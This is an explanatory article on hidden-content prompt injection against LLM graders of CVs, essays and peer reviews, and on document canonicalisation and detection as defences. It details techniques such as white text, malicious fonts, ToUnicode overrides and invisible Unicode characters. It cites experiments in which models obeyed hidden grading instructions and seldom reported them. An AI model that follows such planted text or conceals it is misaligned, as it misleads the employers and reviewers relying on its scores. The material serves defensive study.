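# Document canonicalisation as a defence against hidden content in LLM grading

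## What are hidden-content attacks on LLM graders, and what is document canonicalisation?

Document canonicalisation is the conversion of every submitted file to one standard form before evaluation. One use is to protect LLM graders, which are language models that score, rank or review documents such as CVs, essays, grant proposals and scientific papers. Some applicants and authors try to raise their grades by adding hidden content, which is text that software can extract from a file but a person viewing the page does not see. The most familiar example is white text on a white page. If the conversion works, it removes the hidden text before the model reads the document, so the model grades only what a human reader would see.

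Grading is unusually exposed to this kind of manipulation because the person being graded writes the grader's input. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a study of CV screening, treats the employer as trusted and the candidate as untrusted because the candidate gains from a good score.

### From upload to score

In Barach's worked example, a fictional data engineer, Jordan Chen, uploads a CV that lists Python and SQL. The file also contains an instruction to give the candidate top marks, written in white at font size zero.

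When a recruiter opens the file, a program renders it as a page, applying the colour and size of every character, so the recruiter sees a name, a job title and a list of skills. Screening software often uses text extraction instead, which reads characters from the file's internal data rather than from the rendered page. That data stores colour and size as separate properties, and an extractor that collects only characters leaves those properties out. The white line therefore comes out as ordinary text, directly below the skills. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) uses the same route in an experiment where a supermarket cashier competes with a computational linguist. The cashier's white text reaches the model through the normal extraction step of the applicant tracking system, the software employers use to collect and sort applications.

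A render-extract gap is any difference in content between the rendered page and the extracted text. White text is the simplest cause, and *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) traces others to choices that the PDF specification leaves open.

The software then assembles the prompt, the whole text that the model receives. Barach's version opens with the employer's instructions, which ask for a score from 0 to 100 based on demonstrated skills, experience and credentials. In the simplest design, the extracted CV comes next, and nothing marks where it begins. The white line is now the last sentence of the prompt, in the same plain text as the employer's instructions. If the model follows it, the recruiter sees a high score for a weak CV and nothing on the page that explains it.

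The white colour hides the text from the recruiter and has no effect on the model. An attacker's text has to survive extraction while staying invisible on the page, and a small change in how someone views the file can reveal it. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, describes a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, who turned all the text in a CV black for review and found a line addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom. The applicant, who had got the idea from TikTok, was not hired.

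### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection means putting text in material that a model processes in order to change what the model does. The term dates from 2022 and invites comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far. When an employer asks a model to assess an applicant's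 CV, the request and the CV are both part of that same sequence of tokens.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this observation into a theorem. A model first maps each token to a vector, and it uses the same map for the whole prompt, so a token such as "score" starts with the same vector in the instructions as in the CV. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

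½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations: 0 if they have identical distributions, 1 if they do not overlap at all. Any overlap therefore leaves some error. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces the model's decisions, and that finite training cannot cover every way of encoding a message. They conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect protection. Designs that process instructions and documents in separate encoders, or that leave the decision to an external mechanism, fall outside the theorem.

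Overlap is obvious for the starting vectors, but Pant and colleagues assume that it continues in the later layers, where a model could in principle keep track of who wrote what. Their proof also concerns only what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. The assumption about later layers still looks realistic, because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by how text sounds, even when it is labelled as coming from someone else. This is a problem for the obvious defence, which is to put markers around the CV and warn the model about the text between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such markers and warnings as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

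### Orders and claims

Hidden text can contain either instruction injections, which tell the grader what to do, or data injections, which add claims or keywords without giving an instruction. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from a search of nearly 200,000 CVs held by the hiring platform hireEZ. One CV contained the hidden instruction "Hire Me", while another had a concealed list of software build tools (Ant, Maven, Gradle). Prompt injection isn't always meant to improve a grade. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports a hidden line in a CV that asked for a story about Shrek and Donkey.

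Only instruction injection exploits the missing boundary. A model that credits a candidate with knowing Maven because the word "Maven" is in the extracted text is doing what the employer asked. The error comes from the input, so even a model that followed only the employer's instructions would make it.

This matters in practice because data injection made up more than 90 per cent of the hidden injections that Zhang and colleagues found. They suggest this is because many screening systems first parse a CV into fields such as skills, experience and education, then match those fields against the job's requirements. The words "Hire Me" fit no field and are probably discarded, whereas a hidden skill is added to the skills field and counted. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the data contained no hiring decisions.

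### From keyword stuffing to peer review

Data injection is older than LLM grading. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and job text in CVs from 2019, when the likely targets were conventional parsers and keyword searches. Hackaday's *Get That Dream Job, With A Bit Of Text Injection* (2023) points out that disreputable search-engine marketers used the same trick on web pages. Schneier's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023) relays a Washington Post report about applicants who pasted keywords, or the whole job description, into their CVs in white text. Schneier doubted that this would get many people hired, since somebody would eventually notice that they lacked the skills.

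Language models made it possible to hide instructions as well. In early 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker doesn't interact with the model directly but leaves text where the model is likely to read it later. That March, by Murray's account, a researcher named Riedl added white text to a personal web page and made Microsoft's Bing chatbot return false information. Greshake then tried the idea on a CV. Hackaday reported on 20 May 2023 that tiny white text in a PDF led the chatbot in Bing's sidebar to answer yes when asked whether to hire him. Another injected text made a summarising tool write about puppies.

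Scientific authors began using hidden prompts later. In November 2024 Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, suggested on social media that authors could put prompts in their manuscripts to avoid bad reviews from LLMs. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported concealed prompts in arXiv preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries, and the journal Nature counted 18 such preprints. TechSpot, which summarised both investigations, also described a paper with a request, in white text beneath the abstract, that LLM reviewers give only a positive review.

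*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) sorts the hidden prompts into four types, from simple requests for praise to detailed evaluation frameworks. One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the prompt as a honeypot, a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence because the prompts consistently served their authors' interests. This is a good objection, since a trap only needs to leave a recognisable trace in the review, and praise is hard to recognise as one.

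The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the same distinction in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025. The statement classes a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if its purpose is to obtain a favourable review from an LLM, but as acceptable if it only detects LLM use. ICML had forbidden reviewers to write their reviews with LLMs that year, but under the statement this does not excuse authors, just as an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer may not accept it. The organisers found a handful of offending papers among those already accepted. They did not withdraw the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably booked their travel, but they reported the cases to the conference's oversight committee and board. Under the harsher rules for 2026, set out in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, prompt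 injection is grounds for rejecting every submission by the same author, whether or not all the co-authors knew.

ICML also used its own exception for the 2026 conference, when the organisers put a hidden instruction in each submitted PDF for any LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that most frontier models complied more than 80 per cent of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline, and that the rate may have depended on how a model read the PDF. Hidden text could therefore still steer leading models in 2026, at least when the instruction was innocuous.

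### Changing the file, flagging it, or training the model

Canonicalisation processes every submitted file in the same way so that, ideally, two submissions that look the same to a reader give the model the same input. In Barach's system, one processing path prepares the text for the model by keeping only what a browser would draw, deleting invisible characters, and replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones. This doesn't require judging the applicant's motives. The path removes hidden text whether it is a stray fragment from a CV template or an invented degree.

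Detection flags manipulated files, usually so that a person can decide what to do. Barach runs it on a parallel path, which produces a risk score and a list of findings. A false alarm puts an honest applicant under suspicion. If the detector misses a file and nothing cleans it, the hidden text reaches the grader. Searching the extracted text for suspicious phrases is not enough, because the text alone does not show which phrases were hidden on the page. Murray's paper about hidden prompts, for example, contains many visible ones. PhantomLint therefore renders the suspicious part of the page as an image, reads it with optical character recognition (OCR, software that extracts text from images), and reports any text that is in the file but missing from the image. Canonicalisation can use the same comparison to produce a cleaned text instead of a warning.

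Developers can also leave the file unchanged and train the model to resist injected instructions. This has worked better than many expected. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that, on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called that model its most robust yet on the same benchmark. These rates are hard to compare with ICML's 80 per cent, because the benchmark tested newer models and ICML's request for two stock phrases probably gave models little reason for suspicion.

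This kind of resistance does not help against data injection, because a hidden list of build tools contains no instruction to resist, and a model that has only the extracted text cannot know that the list was invisible. Canonicalisation removes hidden data and hidden instructions in the same way, provided that it reproduces what a reader would see. It leaves visible text in place, including invented qualifications in ordinary black type, which Barach sets aside as a problem of truthfulness.

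## How can a file show a person one text and give a model another?

A PDF stores a page as a series of drawing commands. The text in those commands consists of character codes, which are numbers whose meaning depends on the font. To display the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and runs the matching glyph program, a short set of instructions that draws one character shape. The viewer can do this without identifying which letter the shape represents.

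Text extraction starts from the same codes but converts them to characters by a separate process, which Side Liu and Jiang Ming describe in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*. The extractor first looks for a ToUnicode table, an optional part of the font that matches each code with a character in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. If the font has no such table, the extractor uses the font's encoding to find the glyph name for each code, then looks that name up in a list that Adobe publishes. If the encoding is missing too, it treats the raw code as a Unicode number. Programs handle these fallbacks differently, so two extractors can produce different text from the same file. A PDF can also contain ActualText, replacement text for a stretch of the page, which some extractors return instead of the decoded characters.

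Both features have legitimate uses. ToUnicode tables let people search and copy text in fonts with unusual character codes, and ActualText supports accessibility software. The ISO standard for PDF does not require the rendered page and the extracted text to match.

### Four kinds of gap in PDFs

Liu and Ming found 25 distinct render-extract gaps and sorted them into four families by cause.

Three of the gaps are semantic overrides, in which a ToUnicode table or an ActualText entry supplies text that differs from the shapes on the page. In one illustration, the page shows the word SAFE, but an extractor that uses ActualText returns FRAUD. A false entry in a ToUnicode table has a wider effect because it changes every occurrence of a character in that font. For example, if the table maps the code for R to the letter A, every R in that font is extracted as an A.

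Hidden text is the largest family, with 11 gaps. The text may be white, tiny or fully transparent, or it may lie beyond the edge of the page, behind another object or in a layer that is switched off. PDF also has a text mode that keeps characters in the file without drawing them. The hidden part can be very short. In one of Liu and Ming's test files, the page shows the review code LARK-27, but extractors return that code with three extra characters at the end.

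In the three reading-order splits, every word is visible, but the file stores the words in a different order from the one a person reads. Suppose a page has two columns, with A and B in the top row, C and D in the middle and E and F at the bottom. A person reads A B C D E F. If the file stores the left column first, an extractor that follows the stored order returns A C E B D F. On an academic transcript with courses on the left and marks on the right, this would separate every mark from its course.

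The remaining eight gaps are font-decoding splits, in which a viewer can draw the page but the font lacks information that an extractor needs. One test font displays ABC, but extractors that fall back on glyph names return CAB. Another font lacks a single field, so some extractors read the stored bytes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters where the page shows English.

Fourteen of the 25 gaps therefore involve no hidden text, so a program that searches for invisible writing finds nothing to remove. An override is more useful to an applicant than a font-decoding split because it can put any sentence in front of the model. The font-decoding splits in the catalogue mostly yield scrambled or missing characters, which seem more likely to lower a grade than to raise it. These splits also arise by accident. Liu and Ming found the relevant font structures in 6.81 per cent of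 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 findings they checked by hand were innocent, mostly by-products of the typesetting system TeX.

### PDF Mirage and malicious fonts

Scrambled text helps an author when the software is looking for plagiarism. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) showed this using fonts whose character codes did not match their shapes, so a page could display a copied paper while the plagiarism checker Turnitin extracted gibberish. Total gibberish would have produced a similarity score of zero, which is itself suspicious because honest papers share common phrases. The researchers therefore left some of the text intact in their tests with ten published papers, aiming for scores between 5 and 15 per cent.

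Markwood and colleagues' attack on reviewer assignment is closer to the manipulation of LLM graders. Some conferences choose reviewers by comparing the vocabulary of a submission with that of each reviewer's own papers. An author colluding with a reviewer could put terms that reviewer often uses underneath the visible words, and the software would match the two. Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the assignment system of INFOCOM, a networking conference, and loaded it with 2,094 papers by 114 members of a security conference's programme committee. They could steer masked submissions to one chosen reviewer or to several, and a person who opened such a paper would have seen nothing odd.

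They also planted masked documents in search engines. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed the false text, but the attack failed on Google. A later journal paper, *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (2025), includes Google among the affected search engines and extends the idea to QR codes and barcodes.

None of the targeted services used OCR, because of its cost. Markwood and colleagues proposed a check that needs less OCR, in which software draws each character of an embedded font once and runs OCR on the resulting image. A paper might contain 50,000 to 75,000 characters but only 100 to 2,000 distinct combinations of character and font. The check is well suited to false fonts, but it would not detect ordinary white text, because the font is correct.

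Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, tested language models on PDFs and web pages in which malicious fonts disguised prompts, some promoting a company slogan and others a political view. The slogan prompts succeeded in 70 per cent of PDF trials and about 47 per cent of web-page trials, and the political prompts in about 63 and 20 per cent respectively. These rates are weak evidence about current models, since the newest model tested was GPT-4.1. The font mechanism has not changed, however, and it is simpler on a web page than in a PDF. A web page has no ToUnicode table, so the model reads the characters in the page's source and the font affects only what a person sees. Murray built an extreme version to test PhantomLint, in which every character in the font is blank and a whole sentence disappears from view.

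### How exposed were real programs and services?

Liu and Ming started from the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable index of the PDF standard, rather than a list of known tricks. They had a language model use the index to propose places where a viewer and an extractor might differ. They turned the proposals into 532 groups of test files, ran these through several PDF programs, and kept the 72 groups in which the extracted text differed from program to program. Many of these groups had the same cause, and merging them left the 25 gaps. They do not claim that the catalogue is complete.

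They then tested 16 pieces of PDF software with a one-page file for each gap. Ten of the programs both render pages and extract text, so Liu and Ming could compare each program's text with its own picture of the page. The other six produce text for language models. Every gap appeared in at least one program. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, with 9, while PDFium, the open-source engine in Google's Chrome browser, had 22. Acrobat's count is low partly because it exported no usable text from several of the files with faulty fonts, which Liu and Ming recorded as a failure rather than a gap. Among the tools that produce text for models, the count ranged from 10 for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF.

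In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent documents to seven commercial models through their makers' programming interfaces (APIs) and asked for a short summary or the answer to a question. Each document had one answer or claim on the page and another in the extractable text. They counted a service as exposed to a gap if it returned the planted content at least once in ten calls. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 of the 25 gaps and GPT-5.4 to 21, with the other five services in between.

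One success in ten calls is a lenient threshold, but it hardly affects the result, because 161 of the 169 successful combinations of service, gap and task worked in at least eight. In 1,260 control runs with the gap removed, no service returned the planted content. The counts show how many mechanisms worked, not how likely a real applicant is to succeed. The planted text contained only false facts and no instructions, so these were tests of data injection.

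OpenDataLoader was the only extractor in the test advertised as protecting against hidden prompts in PDFs. It removed text of near-zero size, text squashed to zero height and text in switched-off layers, but let through the other eight kinds of hidden text, including plain white text. It also passed on a false ToUnicode table and two reading-order splits, which a visibility filter does not cover.

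The service for Kimi K2.6 seemed to have its own filter. It usually dropped hidden paragraphs but often kept a few hidden characters on the same line as visible text. This is a weakness in a grader because a few characters can change a degree class or a number of years of experience.

Gemini 3's web chat gave the best result on one-page files. It returned none of the planted content, probably because it looked at pictures of the pages, while the API for the same model was exposed to 12 gaps. Liu and Ming then padded the files with harmless pages. At 40 and 80 pages, the web chat still returned nothing that was absent from the page. At 120 pages, with the manipulated page at the end, 21 of the 25 gaps got through, and the service did not notify the user of any change. Liu and Ming infer that it switched to text extraction for long files, probably to save money, though they could observe only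 its answers. CVs rarely run to 120 pages, but theses and grant applications with appendices can, and their authors decide how long to make them.

### Word files, spreadsheets and web pages

A Word file is a ZIP archive of many smaller files. The main text is in one, while headers, footers, comments and other material have files of their own. Word also lets an author mark a passage as hidden, which removes it from the normal view without deleting it. Liu and Ming, with three co-authors, searched the specification for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files for gaps between what a file contains and what it displays. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) confirmed 21 such gaps and found that all nine Word extractors it tested returned passages marked as hidden.

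Extractors' output varies more for the other places where a Word file can hold unseen text, such as descriptions of images and tables, text boxes positioned off the page, and alternative content for older versions of Word. Of the nine programs, only pandoc returned table descriptions. python-docx returned hidden passages but nothing from the other seven Word mechanisms, which makes it look like a safe choice.

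In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) found that python-docx leaves out six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Across ten extractors for Office files, Li counted 19 places where at least one program returned something invisible, and 12 where at least one dropped something visible. A model could therefore miss qualifications that an honest applicant lists in a text box. In a sample of 1,000 public Word files, 12 per cent had text in a text box and 56 per cent had a footer. Seven per cent contained hidden text, so the hidden-text attribute alone is poor evidence of cheating.

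A hidden fragment can also change a visible word. In one of Li's files, the page shows "authorized", but a hidden "un" comes directly before it, so extractors produce "unauthorized". This misled five of eight chat assistants and coding agents in at least nine of ten trials. A filter that reads the extracted text would find an ordinary English word.

Spreadsheets, which some grant applicants submit as budgets, can mislead a model even when nothing is hidden. Excel stores a cell's number separately from its display format. Li's example cell stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its format shows amounts in thousands. Six of seven extractors returned 1,000,000. A cell can also contain a formula and a saved result. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file, but many extractors return the saved result even if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that all eight spreadsheet extractors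 they tested did this.

A web page's styling code can stop a passage from being displayed, make it transparent or place it thousands of pixels outside the window. Comments and metadata in the source never appear on the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers, and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. Around 70 per cent were in parts that a browser does not render. That share does not apply to submitted files, because many of the instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page and which an uploaded file does not have.

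Their tests of 13 models are more relevant to grading. When the models received a page as plain text, up to 8 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.2 to 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure. Plain text apparently removes clues that help a model recognise an injected instruction. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) similarly point out that converting a PDF to plain text removes the positions, fonts and drawing modes that could show a sentence was invisible.

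### Invisible and look-alike characters

Even a plain-text file can give a model text that a person doesn't see, because viewers do not draw some characters. Li writes that plain-text formats allow little divergence, since a viewer shows the characters that the file stores. This is right about layout but overlooks these invisible characters.

Unicode has many invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 characters from Unicode's control and format categories in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Of these, 130 neither showed a mark nor disturbed the layout. The number would differ in other programs, since a character that one editor ignores may appear as a box or a space in another.

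Tag characters are the most direct way to write an invisible message. They are a deprecated block of Unicode that duplicates every ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark, and almost no font displays them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read tag characters as normal text and follow instructions written in them. The paper applies the technique to assignment briefs, where an instructor's invisible message can expose students who paste the brief into a chatbot.

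Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the line, can also carry a message, but only in code. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) compares them with tag characters. A 12-character message needs 12 tag characters or 96 zero-width ones, and the model has to work out the code before it can read the zero-width version. The experiments range from no hint to a full explanation of the code in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model's operator writes. An applicant does not control those instructions, so the condition without a hint is the closest to a real submission.

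Software can find invisible characters by their Unicode numbers, without looking at the page. Look-alike characters are harder to detect. The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а are identical in many fonts but have different numbers, so a search for a banned phrase misses a copy in which one letter is Cyrillic. Comparing shapes can also fail. When Markwood and colleagues ran OCR on individual characters, it read the Icelandic letter þ as p, and their checker treated a legitimate character as a forgery until they added a list of similar shapes. Unicode also has characters that reverse the direction of writing, so the order of the text on the screen can differ from its order in the file.

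### Why the ingestion software matters more than the model

Ingestion software is everything that turns an uploaded file into the model's input. When Liu and Ming kept the model the same but changed the ingestion route, the number of exposed PDF gaps, out of 25, often changed.

| Model | Official API | Cloud provider | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
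| Gemini 3 | 12 | not tested | 0 (one-page files) |

Changing the model while keeping the route made less difference. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability, but all three were exposed to the same 15 gaps. OpenAI's count fell from 21 with GPT-5.4 to 18 with GPT-5.5. The three gaps that closed were text off the page, text of near-zero size and text of zero height. Azure had already closed these three for GPT-5.4, which suggests that the improvement came from a change in how OpenAI's service prepares files rather than from a more capable model.

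Running a model locally did not avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for doing this, passed on the false text for 16 and 17 gaps respectively. ActualText affected neither application, but only because their extractors do not support it.

The Office results follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues found that three Claude models of different ability, all using the same extraction tools, were exposed to the same 16 of 21 gaps. The outcome can also depend on the extractor's version. Pandoc 3.8.3 missed text boxes positioned off the page, while pandoc 3.10 returned them. Because a routine update can open a gap, an employer who has tested a screening system would need to test it again after each change to the software or its settings.

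Li isolated the effect in newer models by giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text, with the same neutral questions. Every model answered wrongly in all ten trials of each scenario when the extraction was misleading, and every answer was right when it was clean. Opus 5.5 checked an inflated invoice total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those too, so the sum matched. The model reasoned properly, but nothing in its input could have revealed the mistake.

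This is strong evidence for systems in which fixed software prepares the text, but weaker evidence for agents, which can choose how to open a file. In October 2026 Li gave five kinds of manipulated Office file to four chat assistants and four coding agents, and the files misled them in 64 per cent of 400 trials. Claude's chat assistant was wrong in 80 per cent of its trials, while Claude Code, an agent from the same company, was wrong in 24 per cent. Google's Gemini assistant was wrong in 100 per cent, and Google's agent Antigravity in 22 per cent. The more resistant agents had unpacked the archive and looked at its parts instead of relying on a standard extractor.

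Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose among several models. Two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read only the extracted text and were wrong in all 50 trials. Grok 4.6 was never wrong, because it also used a vision-language model, which takes images as input, to read the rendered page.

Agents do not always make the same choice. GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, misread the order of text on a slide in three of ten trials with the same file. If a grader chooses how to open each submission separately, it can read identical files from two applicants differently.

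## How common is hidden content in applications, and does it change grades?

The largest count of hidden text in real applications comes from the hiring platform hireEZ. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector over 196,682 CVs from the platform and flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent. They did not test whether the hidden text worked, because the CVs had no hiring decisions attached and trying insertions on live screening systems could have harmed applicants. Evidence about effects therefore comes from experiments, where results range from almost no change in the grade to a model accepting every paper after one or two sentences are inserted.

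### How many CVs contain hidden text?

The CVs came from two databases. A product that matches applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 CVs from July 2024 to November 2025, and 1.19 per cent of them had hidden injections. Several employers' applicant tracking systems supplied another 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025, and 0.91 per cent of those had them.

In the tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate also fell, from around 1.5 per cent in mid-2024 to around 1.0 per cent in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that manipulated CVs have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but in their tracking-system data the rate had returned to its old level by late 2025. The number of manipulated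 CVs in the matching product still kept growing, because applications grew faster than the rate fell.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible, but the data don't test them. Duke University, where some of the researchers work, said in July 2026 that tutorials, templates and online videos were spreading the tactic, according to Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026). The article also reproduces a post by Ya'el Courtney, a scientist who was hiring a laboratory technician and found white 2.25-point text among the applications.

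The figure of 1 per cent could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues call it a lower bound because their detector can miss hidden text, but the detector also raises false alarms. Their manual checks suggest that about 14 per cent of the flagged CVs were flagged wrongly, which would leave roughly 1,750 manipulated CVs, or 0.9 per cent. Missed cases are harder to estimate. The researchers inspected 100 CVs that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But even if 1 per cent of passed CVs contained hidden text, which would double the total number of manipulated CVs, a sample of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

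Hidden text also does not always show that the applicant meant to cheat. *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, relays the researchers' warning that some applicants may have used a template that already contained hidden content.

The rate applies only to CVs on one platform. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publish to Perish* that Lin's examples of hidden prompts in scientific papers came from targeted searches for phrases such as "positive review". These searches find only predictable wording, so they cannot show what share of papers contain a hidden prompt.

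### What do applicants hide?

Data injection accounted for 90.5 per cent of the manipulated CVs in the matching product and 95.7 per cent in the tracking systems. Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Others hid invented work experience, professional certificates or sentences copied from the job advertisement.

The percentages imply that only about 140 of the nearly 200,000 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions to the model. Press coverage has blurred the difference between these instructions and other hidden content. Black Enterprise, for example, reported that at least 1 per cent of the CVs contained hidden instructions.

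About 60 per cent of the instructions combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its task and then declaring the applicant highly qualified. Another 28 per cent were simple directives like "Hire Me". Zhang and colleagues found no optimised attacks, in which an attacker uses software to search for a string of characters that steers a particular model. These strings often look like nonsense and are common in academic research. The applicants wrote ordinary sentences, so experiments with simple wording are the closest to current practice.

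Instructions made up a larger share in the matching product (9.5 per cent) than in the tracking systems (4.3 per cent). Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of possible growth because the matching product's CVs are more recent. The evidence is weak, since the two databases also draw on different applicants.

Hidden text appeared in CVs from many professions and levels of seniority. In the matching product, the rate was 1.26 per cent among applicants with a master's degree and 1.07 per cent among those with a bachelor's degree. It was lowest among people with doctorates, at just under 0.6 per cent in both databases, but that figure is based on only 12 manipulated CVs. Rates were above average for entry-level and executive candidates and below average for managers. Engineering and information technology had the most cases, mainly because they had the most applicants.

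### The Wharton grading experiment

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports the largest of the grading experiments, with roughly 40,000 trials on 144 papers. Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were longer research papers from SSRN, an online archive. The models gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale so that an injection had room to raise them.

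Each model graded every paper ten times without an injection and ten times under each of six injection conditions. The injection was either one sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Both versions told the model to give full marks. The long one also said it overrode all earlier instructions and told the model not to mention the message.

Injections raised the scores given by the three frontier models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) by about 2.6 percentage points on average, or a quarter of a mark out of 10. They raised the scores given by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 points, or two marks out of 10.

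Gemini 3 Pro was the one clear exception to the frontier average. Injections at the beginning or middle of the research papers raised the scores it gave by more than 10 points, and the long version caused most of the increase. Injections at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, was most vulnerable to injections at the end. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed in any condition. Long injections had more than twice the effect of short ones across the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

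Wanjura and colleagues consider 2.6 points negligible for most practical grading. This seems right for a single essay with a wide pass band, but a small increase could matter more when ranking similar candidates. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that even self-promotion with no new qualifications reliably improved a candidate's rank when applicants were of similar quality and few of them used it.

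The models almost never reported the manipulation. Frontier models mentioned an injection in 1.4 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, in 0.1 per cent, and GPT-4o mini in none. Mentions were more common with the short injection (2.3 per cent) than with the long one (0.6 per cent), perhaps because the long one included an instruction not to mention it. A teacher relying on the models' comments would have missed nearly every attempt, including the failed ones.

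These were plain-text injections, so the experiment measured how a model responds once hidden text reaches it. The researchers used only simple wording and warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects.

### Experiments on peer review

Experiments from 2025 found much larger effects on reviews of scientific papers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, asked ten models to use the conference's own form to review 1,000 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. In one condition, a short insertion before the paper praised it and asked for high scores; in another, it condemned the paper and asked for low ones.

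GPT-5 mini rated 54 per cent of the papers positively without an insertion and 100 per cent with the favourable one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose only from 94 to 100 per cent, but it could not have risen further. The hostile insertion is a better test of such lenient graders, and it made five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, reject every paper. Three open models barely reacted to either insertion. These models also gave ratings that were not on the form in 56 to 70 per cent of their reviews, so Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate.

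Even without an insertion, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated papers so favourably that an author would have had little reason to add one. Human reviewers, by comparison, gave positive ratings 43 per cent of the time, and the models' prompt stated that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of its papers.

Collu and colleagues inserted each of the five hidden prompts that Lin had found in real preprints into two rejected ICLR papers, uploaded the PDFs to ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The prompts had no measurable effect. In the first of these tests, the model listed weaknesses as usual despite a hidden instruction not to. Some of the researchers whom journalists exposed in 2025 may therefore have risked their reputations without getting better reviews, at least if their reviewers used GPT-4o.

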